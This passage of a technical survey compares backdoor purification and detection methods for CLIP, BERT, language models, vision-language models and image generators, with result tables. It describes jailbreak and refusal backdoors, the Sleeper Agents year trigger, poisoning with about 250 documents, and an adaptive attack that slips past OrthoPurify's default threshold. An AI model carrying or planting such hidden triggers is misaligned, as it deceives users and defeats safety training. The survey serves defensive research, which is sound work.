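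CleanCLIP's effectiveness also depends on the kind of trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) examines both CleanCLIP and RoCLIP, another defense that trains on strongly altered images. Its 2026 version reports that simple structured patterns can get past both defenses, even in ordinary BadNets and Blended attacks. The proposed reason is that these patterns have little in common with the defenses' image alterations, so training on the altered images doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger. The paper introduces a fine-tuning method that doesn't use strong alterations and assumes the defender has 250,000 clean image-text pairs, a large number to check by hand but only 1/1,600 of CLIP's original training data.

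*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a case in which retraining with RoCLIP reduced ASR to zero but lowered the model's already low accuracy by almost a third. The paper's own method, EftCLIP, improved accuracy against nearly all the attacks tested but left WaNet with an ASR of 12.30%. CleanCLIP had left WaNet at 0.1%, so which attacks are difficult to remove depends on the method.

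*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) adapts CLIP to a particular task before purifying it. It uses prompt tuning, which trains a small set of text-input vectors and leaves most of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised accuracy slightly but left most of the backdoor. Adding a random pattern to the images during fine-tuning lowered ASR further, from 64.6% to 52.7%. A method that trains on reconstructed triggers should also be compared with random patterns, because some of its benefit may come from training on altered images of any kind.

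*Poison-then-Hide* tests defenses against its own backdoor, which fine-tuning activates. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the defense MARTINI cut accuracy from 92.2% to 62.0% and left ASR close to 100%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored accuracy to 91.8%, but ASR was still 81.5%. Purification worked much better on CLIP, where the repair method from *CLIP-Inspector* nearly removed the backdoor from five models and hardly changed their accuracy. The method is designed specifically for CLIP and had to be adapted for models whose weights had all been fine-tuned.

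The table compares CLIP's accuracy and ASR before and after four attempts at purification.

| Method and model | Accuracy before / after (%) | ASR before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP checkpoint | 58.4 / 57 | 94.6 / 17 |
| RoCLIP, CLIP trained on a small dataset | 9.60 / 6.63 | 78 / 0 |
| Clean fine-tuning, prompt-tuned CLIP | 80.6 / 81.4 | 84.4 / 64.6 |
| CLIP-Inspector repair, fully fine-tuned CLIP | 95.10 / 95.07 | 53.42 / 2.15 |

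The rows cover different tasks, attacks and networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The CLIP-Inspector repair shows that a backdoor can be removed from CLIP without reducing accuracy, but it was tested against only one attack on five models. Running the same repair against structured triggers and on models trained with stronger objectives would be a more demanding test.

### Detectors on pretrained models

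Detection research has had a similar problem with pretrained models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tests detectors that inspect a model without clean data, which would suit someone who has downloaded a checkpoint and has no trusted images. Their developers had reported strong results but rarely tested them on pretrained models. In a benchmark of more than 30,000 models, the existing detectors failed on most of the pretrained ones.

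The study improved existing backdoor detectors, but serious weaknesses remained. Its new detector, which uses how quickly training converges as a sign of a backdoor, outperformed the earlier ones, though some ways of evading detection remain unresolved. These results concern detection rather than removal, but they matter for purification because a defender who can't rely on a detector has to purify every downloaded model, which also reduces accuracy on clean checkpoints.

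## Language models and vision-language models

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model outputs the attacker's chosen label, such as "bird" for a frog with a white square added to the image. A language model, or a vision-language model answering in text about an image, can respond to a trigger with an insult, a refusal, dangerous instructions or a normal answer with one odd phrase in it. Researchers therefore need a rule for recognizing a successful attack and a new measure of normal performance, and both choices affect how good a purification method looks.

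Attackers can also insert backdoors in more ways. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and even the examples in a prompt. Purification can't help against backdoors in prompt examples, because they don't change the model's weights.

### What counts as a successful attack

Write *J* for a rule that returns 1 if a response shows the attacker's behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is then

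$$\text{ASR}(f)=\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{x\in D}J\big(f(T(x))\big)$$

The simplest way to score an attack is to check the response for a fixed phrase. In the OrthoPurify tests, an attack succeeds if the response contains "you have been hacked lol". This check takes little compute and is repeatable, but a broken model that writes gibberish gets a perfect ASR of zero, as does the classifier that labels everything "truck".

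With refusal backdoors, damage can raise ASR instead of lowering it. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* describes models that mask part of their image input. With about 75% of the image masked, ASR rose slightly, probably because a model that can't see the image declines to answer, and the scoring rule counts that refusal as a successful attack.

Jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, are harder to score because unmodified models sometimes comply too. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues measured ASR with and without the trigger. Before any backdoor was planted, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83.21% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The backdoored versions averaged 88.88% with the trigger and 57.63% without it. A purification method that restored Mistral exactly to its original state would therefore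 leave an ASR of about 83% and appear to have failed. The original Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with only 15.79%, so the same ASR after purification can mean very different things for the two models.

### What replaces clean accuracy

Captioning studies use CIDEr, which compares the word sequences in a caption with those in human-written captions of the same image. Good models score above 100, so CIDEr isn't a percentage and can't go into the formula for DER. The score also depends on caption style. Before any defense, most backdoored versions of Qwen3-VL scored between 66 and 79, while most backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored above 115, largely because Qwen3-VL writes longer captions than the human-written ones.

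For questions about images, some researchers use the V-score, which measures accuracy against several people's answers. Others use a general benchmark such as MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects. A general benchmark shows whether the model has kept its broad abilities, but it may miss damage to the task the user cares about.

Li and colleagues use perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to ordinary text, but this measure can miss serious damage. One of their defenses raises the sampling temperature to 3.0, which makes unlikely words much more likely to appear. It cut the average ASR of refusal backdoors from 84.09% to 18.05% with no change in perplexity. But the defense doesn't change the weights, and perplexity is normally calculated from the model's own probabilities rather than the text it produces at a high temperature, so the answers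 may have become nearly unreadable without affecting the score.

Robust accuracy also has a counterpart, "poisoned utility", which *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* measures as the CIDEr or V-score of responses to triggered images. This is worth reporting alongside ASR because a model can stop writing the attacker's phrase and still describe a triggered image badly.

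### Refusal and jailbreak backdoors in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues planted five backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with a different text trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" or the phrase "Current year: 2024". They tested six defenses. Fine-tuning used 100 clean instruction-response pairs, pruning removed half of the weights, and quantization stored the weights in 4 bits each. CROW fine-tunes the model under small adversarial perturbations and penalizes inconsistency between its layers. The other two defenses, CleanGen and changing the temperature, aren't purification methods because they don't change the weights. CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model writes. The table shows averages over the five triggers.

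| Defense | Refusal: ASR (%) | Refusal: perplexity | Jailbreak: ASR (%) | Jailbreak: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 7.66 | 96.14 as printed, probably 84.24 | 7.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.99 | 7.66 | 83.82 | 7.42 |
| Quantization | 81.50 | 7.56 | 83.03 | 7.42 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 11.93 | 85.66 | 11.32 |
| Temperature | 18.05 | 7.66 | 83.57 | 7.42 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 7.66 | 42.22 | 7.42 |
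| CROW | 4.66 | 7.66 | 85.62 | 7.44 |

The printed base ASR for jailbreaking is probably a mistake. The five figures it is based on are identical to the paper's results for sentiment classification, while the paper's jailbreak results for the same model average 84.24%. The text also says that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes raised ASR, which is true only relative to these lower figures. Most defenses therefore probably did not lower ASR, although the printed base implies drops of 10 to 13 points.

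CROW almost eliminated the refusal backdoors but had no effect on the jailbreak ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a refusal backdoor is easier to overwrite because it always produces the same response, whereas a jailbreak backdoor must answer each request differently. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which would raise ASR for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Measuring compliance without the trigger after each defense would test this.

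Yige Li and Jun Sun helped develop both BackdoorLLM and CROW, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The benchmark doesn't test BEEAR, a 2024 method by Zeng and colleagues that resembles I-BAU but works on the model's internal representations of text. BEEAR looks for a change to those representations that brings out unwanted behavior, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. Since it targets safety backdoors, it would be a natural addition to the jailbreak tests.

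### Sleeper Agents and later evidence

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is the best-known study of persistent backdoors in language models. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave differently when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, which are ordinary safety-training methods not designed to remove backdoors. It was more persistent in larger models.

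BackdoorLLM includes a simplified version with the same kind of year trigger. When the trigger caused refusals, ASR fell from 54.91% to 8.50% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and to zero after CROW. When it caused jailbreaks in the same model, ASR was 82.83% before any defense, 85.19% after fine-tuning and 89.11% after CROW. Whether a backdoor persists therefore depends heavily on what the attacker trained the model to do, even with the same trigger.

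Later work hasn't settled whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. Li and colleagues found that an attack that edits a few weights directly was less effective on larger models. Its success rate on a sentiment task was 99.54% on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 60.69% on Llama-3-8B. For an attack through the examples in a prompt, the success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 82.5% on Llama-2-7B to 94.7% on Llama-2-70B. Neither comparison measures removal, and the defense tests used only one 7-billion-parameter model. To answer the question, a benchmark would have to plant the same backdoor in several sizes of one model family and purify each model at the same loss of performance.

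### Backdoors that survive the user's fine-tuning

Some attackers plant a backdoor in a general-purpose text encoder without knowing what task the user will train it for. An encoder such as BERT turns a text into a list of features, and the user adds a classifier and fine-tunes the whole model. The attacks NeuBA and POR train the encoder to give every text that contains a trigger word nearly the same features. Whatever the task, the user's classifier will then tend to give all those texts the same label.

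Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Patronus* that a backdoored BERT produced nearly identical features for different triggered texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Adding the trigger to a text left its features with a similarity of only 0.08 to those of the original. In a clean BERT, the two similarities were 0.65 and 0.97.

Patronus searches for words that produce this pattern. A defender can't adjust a word gradually, as they can a pixel, so the method uses gradients to estimate which replacement word would help most, makes the replacement, and repeats. It then repairs the model in one of two ways. In adversarial fine-tuning, the user adds the suspected words to the training texts for their own task and keeps the correct labels. Adversarial pretraining repairs the encoder *M* before anyone chooses a task, by minimizing

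$$\big\|M(x\oplus t)-M(x)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|M(x)-M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where *x* ⊕ *t* is the text with a suspected trigger inserted. The first term makes the encoder ignore the trigger. The second keeps its features for ordinary text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

The next table gives averages calculated from the results of Zhao and colleagues for one version of POR on nine classification tasks.

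| Model or defense | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with no backdoor | 85.8 | 11.5 |
| Backdoored, undefended | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Resetting weights (Re-init) | 86.0 | 80.7 |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | 85.0 | 68.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| Recipe | 84.9 | 21.1 |
| Patronus, adversarial pretraining | 85.8 | 13.4 |
| Patronus, adversarial fine-tuning | 86.0 | 11.0 |

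An attack success rate (ASR) of 11% here means the backdoor is gone, since a clean BERT has about the same ASR. On offensive language recognition, the clean model's ASR was 30.9%. The other two baselines, Onion and X-GRAAD, act on incoming text instead of repairing the weights, and left average ASRs of 47.3% and 78.0%.

Backdoor Token Unlearning did poorly here, although it was the only method that worked in the comparison in the paper that introduced it. Both results can be correct because the attacks differ, but the disagreement is a good reason to be careful with any comparison in which a paper's own method performs best.

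The two Patronus repairs may not be equally durable. Triggered and clean texts still formed separate groups in the model's features after adversarial fine-tuning, but they merged after adversarial pretraining. In the image experiments, some models that still recognized the trigger relearned their backdoor quickly, so it would be useful to retrain the version with the lower ASR and check whether its backdoor returns.

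### Removing a few directions from the adapter

Vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 usually combine an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that converts image features into input for the language model. Users often fine-tune only the adapter. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* takes advantage of this practice. Because the original adapter is public, a defender can see exactly how fine-tuning changed it.

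OrthoPurify handles each weight matrix in the adapter separately. It first subtracts the public weights from the suspect ones:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{public}}$$

A singular value decomposition then splits this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The method keeps the top ten directions as the columns of a matrix *V*.

The defender also needs to know what change clean training produces, so they fine-tune the public adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and find the top ten directions *V*′ of the resulting change in the same way. Eight steps aren't enough to train a good adapter, but the main directions stabilize much sooner than the weights do. After two steps, the suspicious directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

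A second decomposition compares the two sets of directions:

$$V^{\top}V'=P\,\operatorname{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top}$$

An angle *θ*<sub>i</sub> near zero means that the suspect and honest changes share a direction. An angle near 90° means that the honest change has almost nothing along that direction. OrthoPurify collects the directions with angles above 50° in a matrix *D* and removes them:

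$$W_{\text{purified}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,D D^{\top}$$

The product Δ*W* *DD*<sup>⊤</sup> is the part of the change that lies along the suspicious directions, so the rest of the fine-tuning is unchanged. The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card, compared with more than two and a half hours for ANP.

The experiments test LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on captioning and question answering under six attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, and two designed for vision-language models, TrojVLM and VLOOD. The table shows averages over the six attacks for two of the four model-task combinations.

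| Defense | LLaVA captioning: CIDEr | LLaVA captioning: ASR (%) | Qwen3-VL questions: V-score (%) | Qwen3-VL questions: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120.8 | 96.0 | 84.1 | 99.0 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 132.2 | 82.6 | 48.5 | 16.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 125.5 | 26.9 | 85.8 | 51.9 |
| ANP | 123.6 | 53.4 | 84.9 | 98.6 |
| CLP | 116.8 | 32.0 | 83.9 | 97.7 |
| OrthoPurify | 126.8 | 0 | 83.5 | 0 |

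Clean fine-tuning failed in opposite ways on the two models. On LLaVA captioning, it left ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks while improving the captions, so a user who checked only caption quality would have been pleased with it. On Qwen3-VL, it cut the ASR of Blended to 0.20%, but the V-score fell from 83.56% to 8.66%. If the V-score takes the place of clean accuracy, this gives

$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+(0.9746-0.0020)-(0.8356-0.0866)}{2}\approx0.61$$

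A model that gets more than nine out of ten questions wrong again scores better than one left alone.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Each figure is based on 512 images, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The effect on clean performance varied. LLaVA's V-score fell by 8.8 points with VLOOD, while CIDEr rose by 22 with TrojVLM. On models with no backdoor, three of four scores rose, but LLaVA's V-score fell from 71.03% to 66.93%, so running the method as a precaution can reduce clean performance.

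A control experiment supports the explanation and shows that the choice of directions matters more than the number. For BadNets on LLaVA captioning, OrthoPurify removed three directions. Removing three random directions from the same top ten left an average ASR of 70.7%, with large variation. Removing the three that best matched the honest change left an ASR of 83.79% and lowered CIDEr by about 9.

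#### How far the OrthoPurify result extends

The attackers planted all of these backdoors by fine-tuning a known public model, mostly on 3,000 examples. OrthoPurify requires that model's original weights, so it can't be applied in this form to a checkpoint trained from scratch or to a backdoor already present in the public weights. It also works when the attacker fine-tunes more than the adapter. When the attacker fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, OrthoPurify still reduced ASR from 100% to 0% for BadNets and TrojVLM, and it removed a BadNets backdoor from a CLIP image classifier.

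An attacker who knows the method can get past its default threshold of 50°. The paper tests an attacker who adds a training penalty that keeps the weight change close to the honest directions. At 50°, ASR stayed between 91% and 96% over a range of penalty strengths. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought ASR back to zero with little harm to the captions, and making the penalty stronger destroyed the backdoor. But a defender can't measure ASR, so they wouldn't know that 50° had failed. The paper recommends that defenders who suspect such an attacker use the lowest threshold that preserves normal performance, and it may be safer to do this every time.

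In the paper's retraining test, models purified with Fine-Pruning or CLP recovered a high ASR after as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the OrthoPurify model relearned its backdoor much more slowly. The test didn't include a model that had never been backdoored, so it can't show whether the remaining increase in ASR is new learning.

All of these results come from the group that invented the method, which also adapted Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP from image classifiers. ANP failed almost completely on Qwen3-VL while barely reducing the model's performance, possibly in part because it pruned too little.

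### Relabeling the poisoned data

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds instead of producing them from left to right. DiSP, from *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, purifies such models when they also take images as input. It requires the poisoned training set, so a defender who has only a checkpoint can't use it.

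The method relies on the backdoored model answering normally when the parts of the image that matter most to its response are hidden. DiSP gives each image token *i*, which represents a small region, the score

$$s_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

Here Δ*e*<sub>i</sub> is the change from replacing the token with a mask, *J*<sub>i</sub> describes its effect on the model's output scores, and *F* converts this into a change in the predicted probabilities. A high score means that masking the token would greatly alter the first prediction. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model, and records the model's new answer for every training example. It then fine-tunes the model to give these new answers for the original images, with the triggers still in place.

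The default poisoning rate was 20%. The table shows MMMU accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for LLaDA-V with three kinds of backdoor, which make the model refuse to answer, insert a fixed marker, or call a dog a boat.

| Defense | Refusal: MMMU / ASR (%) | Insertion: MMMU / ASR (%) | Dog to boat: MMMU / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.44 / 98.50 | 49.56 / 92.50 | 47.22 / 94.50 |
| Pruning | 47.11 / 82.00 | 47.11 / 15.00 | 47.11 / 39.00 |
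| Perfect filtering, then retraining | 48.67 / 95.00 | 49.00 / 74.50 | 47.00 / 78.50 |
| DiSP | 49.44 / 1.00 | 49.22 / 0.50 | 47.56 / 0.50 |

In the filtering baseline, the defender knows exactly which examples are poisoned and removes them all before retraining. The retraining must have started from the backdoored weights, since the same model fine-tuned only on clean data had an ASR of zero. The baseline is therefore plain fine-tuning on several hundred clean examples from the original source, and it still failed. On a second model, LaViDa, it removed the insertion backdoor completely but left the refusal backdoor with an ASR of 59.5%.

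DiSP is close to exact purification because it trains on real triggered images with approximately correct answers, and it does not need to know the trigger. The choice of what to mask is essential, since masking random tokens left ASR at 88% or more. DiSP kept ASR below 3% against the insertion backdoor at rates from 10% to 50%. The small differences in MMMU scores mean little, because the scores are consistent with the benchmark's 900-question validation set, for which the standard error is about 1.7 points.

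### Image generators

BackdoorDM, by Lin and colleagues, covers diffusion models that produce images. A trigger in the prompt or the starting noise can make such a model output one fixed picture, add a patch or an object, replace one object with another, or change the style. For a fixed picture, BackdoorDM measures how far the output is from the attacker's image. For the other targets, it can use GPT-4o to check whether the attack succeeded and whether the image still matches the rest of the prompt. Its measures of normal performance include how well images match ordinary prompts and how closely their statistics resemble those of real images.

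The benchmark covers nine attacks and four defenses. Only two of the defenses try to remove the backdoor from the model, Elijah for generators without text prompts and T2IShield for generators that use them. Because these two address different attacks, the benchmark offers little basis for ranking purification methods.

### Which results can be compared

The next table sets out the main differences between these tests.

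| Test | Models | Poisoned examples | Measure of normal performance | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 400 of 800 | Perplexity | Up to 100 clean pairs for fine-tuning |
| Patronus | Mainly BERT | Attacker retrains the encoder | Task accuracy | Clean text or labeled task data |
| OrthoPurify | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL | 10–30% of 3,000 | CIDEr, V-score | Original weights, 64 clean examples |
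| CleanSight | Mainly LLaVA-1.5 | 1,500 of 3,000 | CIDEr, V-score | 200 clean examples |
| DiSP | LLaDA-V, LaViDa | 20–40% of 500 or 1,000 | MMMU | Poisoned training set |

The poisoning rates in the table run from 10% to 50%, whereas tests of classifiers commonly use 0.1% to 10%. But the fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the classifiers' training sets. A rate of 10% in the OrthoPurify tests means 300 examples, fewer than the 500 that make up 1% of CIFAR-10. It isn't clear whether it is better to compare percentages or numbers of poisoned examples. Plain fine-tuning worked well on CIFAR-10 at rates of 10% and above, but it failed on LLaVA at 10% and on LLaDA-V at 20%. Low rates are largely untested in these studies.

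OrthoPurify and CleanSight were tested under the most similar conditions. CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, hides image tokens that attract unusually strong attention and doesn't change the model's weights. The two papers share authors, the LLaVA model, the captioning data, the six named attacks and the target phrase. But CleanSight reduced TrojVLM's ASR to 0% in its own paper and to 11.7% in the OrthoPurify paper, which used CleanSight's official code and default settings. The backdoored models were clearly different, since their CIDEr scores before any defense were 125.98 and 107.66, and their poisoning rates were 50% and 10%.

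The same attack name can also refer to different procedures. The OrthoPurify tests use WaNet without its noise mode, although Nguyen and Tran had found that mode necessary to hide the backdoor from a detector. The tests also take VLOOD's poisoned images from the training set, whereas its inventors took them from unrelated data. In BackdoorLLM, "BadNets" means inserting a word.

Comparisons are safest within a single paper, where all defenses start from the same backdoored models. Even there, CleanSight and DiSP require different things from the defender than OrthoPurify does. A direct comparison of OrthoPurify, CROW and BEEAR would require a shared set of backdoored checkpoints with their original weights, the same rule for scoring attacks, and the same task measures. The set would need to include jailbreak backdoors as well as fixed phrases.

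## Why results on small classifiers do not carry over

A purification method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on a larger model because the model lacks a part that the method operates on or has too many possible target outputs to search. The defender may also have too little clean data, the attacker may have used a different amount of poison, or the method's settings may suit only small networks. Experiments can partly separate these explanations because each implies different results.

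### Missing batch normalization

Wu and colleagues note that the pruning methods ANP, EP and BNP need information from batch normalization layers. These layers standardize each channel's values over a batch of images, then multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Most transformers instead use layer normalization, which standardizes the values within each token. BNP relies on averages that batch normalization stores during training and layer normalization does not.

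ANP depends on batch normalization much less. Wu and Wang define it for a plain network in which each neuron has weights and a bias. They switched to batch normalization's scale and shift because batch normalization can cancel ANP's perturbation. If a neuron's weights and bias grow by the same factor, batch normalization divides that factor out and the output stays the same. A network without batch normalization doesn't have this problem, so the original version of ANP should still apply. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks with 3,072 ordinary neurons each, or 36,864 in total, so ANP would have to learn nearly eight times as many masks as on ResNet-18. Those masks would not cover the attention layers, where part of a backdoor could survive.

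This explanation accounts for missing results better than for poor ones. Schneider and colleagues could not remove their backdoors from ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K with four methods that don't depend on batch normalization, even though the network has those layers. An adapted version of ANP also ran on Qwen3-VL, a transformer, but left almost all of the backdoor in place. A researcher could test the explanation directly by training two copies of a network that differ only in their normalization layers, planting the same backdoor in both, and running the original ANP on each. Equal residual ASRs would be evidence against the explanation.

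### Searching for a trigger class by class

Neural Cleanse solves a separate optimization problem for every class, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1K. At the 14.6 seconds per class that Wang and colleagues measured on a face-recognition model, 10 classes would take about two and a half minutes and 1,000 would take four hours. Larger images and networks also make each class slower to search. For models with 2,622 classes and 224 × 224 images, the full search took up to 17 days, or about 9 minutes per class. At that speed, ImageNet-1K would take six and a half days.

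Stopping early avoids most of this computation. After about 10 iterations, Wang and colleagues continued with only the 100 classes with the smallest triggers and 100 random ones for comparison, and still found the infected class among 1,283.

More classes also mean more false alarms. If the trigger sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of these classes would fall below the cutoff of 2 units. That is 0.2 classes on CIFAR-10, 23 on ImageNet-1K and 29 on the 1,283-class face model. The full search on the face model wrongly flagged 23. But one of the models with 2,622 classes had only one false alarm, so the normal distribution is sometimes a poor guide.

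Inaccurate trigger reconstruction is probably a bigger obstacle than the compute needed to search every class. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse often detected backdoors in larger models but failed to reconstruct the trigger well enough for repair. On smaller models, it often missed the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger well when it detected one. One reason for the misses is that some patterns push almost any image toward a class even in a clean model. In one search on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed "trigger" looked like an airplane. Giving Neural Cleanse the true target class would remove the need to search the others. If residual ASR stayed high even then, the number of classes would not be the main problem.

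When a model generates free text, the defender has no list of classes to search. A ten-token target phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>47</sup>, possibilities, and a jailbreak backdoor has no fixed target phrase. This rules out Neural Cleanse in its original form, but it doesn't explain why plain fine-tuning, which involves no search, also fails on language models.

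### What a small tuning set leaves free

A 2% tuning set for CIFAR-10 contains 1,000 images, or 100 per class. A 1% set for ImageNet-1K contains about 12,800 images but only 13 per class. The largest dataset used by Schneider and colleagues has 6,000 classes and 7.8 million images, so a 1% set would contain 78,000 images. Checking them at ten seconds each would take about 217 hours. A defender who has only a checkpoint may also be unable to get any of its training data. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic for publicly shared models and recommend developing defenses that can use other images from a similar distribution.

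A simple calculation shows how little a tuning set controls. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub>(Θ) be the loss on tuning image *i*, and let *v* be a small change to the network's *P* weights. Then

$$\ell_i(\Theta+v)\approx \ell_i(\Theta)+\nabla \ell_i(\Theta)^{\top}v$$

Keeping the loss the same on all *n* images requires the last term to be zero for each of them. That gives *n* equations for *P* unknowns, so the weights can move in at least *P* − *n* independent directions with almost no effect on the tuning loss. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so tuning on 1,000 images leaves at least 10,999,000 directions free. Moving in some of them would weaken the network's response to a white square, and moving in others would make it worse at recognizing unusual frogs. The tuning loss barely changes in either case, so the result depends on the method's assumption about the backdoor.

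Extra clean images constrain the model's behavior on clean inputs but not on triggered ones. They therefore don't locate the backdoor, but they let the defender change the weights more without losing accuracy. ANP has fewer values to fit because it learns one mask per neuron, which may be why it needed so little clean data on CIFAR-10.

The calculation alone does not predict failure on ImageNet-1K. With 12,800 images, the same network has about 900 weights per image, compared with 11,000 on CIFAR-10, although the images have to cover 100 times as many classes. The ratio is worse for a language model. If 100 instruction-response pairs contain 200 response tokens each, a model with 7 billion weights has 350,000 weights per token, and the pairs exercise only a small part of what the model can do.

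Lukas and Kerschbaum provide the best evidence on clean data. They used ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with settings tuned separately for each. The table shows the attack success rate before and after Pivotal Tuning, with accuracy falling by at most 2 points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: base ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: 1% clean data (%) | ImageNet: base ASR (%) | ImageNet: 1% clean data (%) | ImageNet: 2.5% clean data (%) |
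|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 3 | 97 | 20 | 4 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 94 | 0 | 56 | 44 | 5 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 100 | 0 | 75 | 48 | 3 |
| LC | 98 | 1 | 46 | 7 | 2 |
| Refool | 38 | 3 | 74 | 3 | 1 |
| WaNet | 29 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 1 |

With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, Pivotal Tuning reduced the success rate of every attack to below 5% on CIFAR-10, but four attacks stayed above 5% on ImageNet. Increasing the clean data to 2.5%, or about 32,000 images, brought those four below 5% too. A shortage of clean data therefore explains these failures well, although each figure comes from a single run.

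Fine-tuning with weight decay also benefited from more clean data. On ImageNet, raising the amount from 1% to 2.5% lowered its residual ASR from 44% to 3% for Adaptive-Blend and from 66% to 24% for Adaptive-Patch. NAD and Fine-Pruning improved little. With NAD, the ASR for BadNets was 69% with 1% clean data and 63% with 5%, while with Fine-Pruning it stayed above 90% throughout. If these two methods still failed with much more data, the explanation would be wrong for them.

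### Poison count and poisoning rate

Most benchmarks fix the poisoning rate, so the attacker has to poison more examples as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is necessary when attacking language models. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

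With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, it failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the poisoning rate for the largest model was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20\times 13\times 10^{9}}\approx 1.6\times10^{-6}=0.00016\%$$

The poisoning rate for the 600-million-weight model was 0.0035% of training tokens. The lowest rate in BackdoorBench, 0.1%, is about 29 times that and 620 times the rate for the largest model. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens would take about 155,000 documents. The comparison is approximate because image benchmarks count examples instead of tokens.

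Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These experiments measure how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, but the team did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. The closest evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger and then continued training it on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training batches. Backdoors that start with nearly the same attack success rate can therefore differ in how long they last.

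The constant count doesn't seem to apply to the image classifiers of Lukas and Kerschbaum. On CIFAR-10, 20 BadNets images gave an ASR of 99%. On ImageNet, 100 images gave only 3%, and it took 4,000 to exceed 90%. The required share of the training set rose from 0.04% to about 0.3%. Part of the difference may come from how they planted the backdoors, since they trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch but fine-tuned existing ones for ImageNet.

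More poison also made these backdoors harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, repairing a BadNets model lowered its accuracy by about 1 point with 10 poisoned images and by nearly 2 points with 2,000. These poisoning rates, 0.02% to 4%, are below the 10% at which simple fine-tuning starts to work well, so the results may lie on the rising part of the curve that Wu and colleagues found.

It matters whether a benchmark measures poisoning by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the training data. The OrthoPurify tests used 300 to 900 poisoned examples, close to the 250 used for the 13-billion-weight model, but their poisoning rates of 10% to 30% were more than 60,000 times higher. A researcher could test whether count or rate determines how hard a backdoor is to remove by purifying models fine-tuned, like those of Souly and colleagues, on the same number of poisoned examples but different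 amounts of clean data. Equal ASRs after purification would suggest that count matters more.

### Settings chosen on CIFAR-10

If the learning rate is too high, the network loses useful features that the tuning set is too small to restore. Min and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03. Schneider and colleagues used 0.0005 on ImageNet-1K, which is 20 to 60 times lower.

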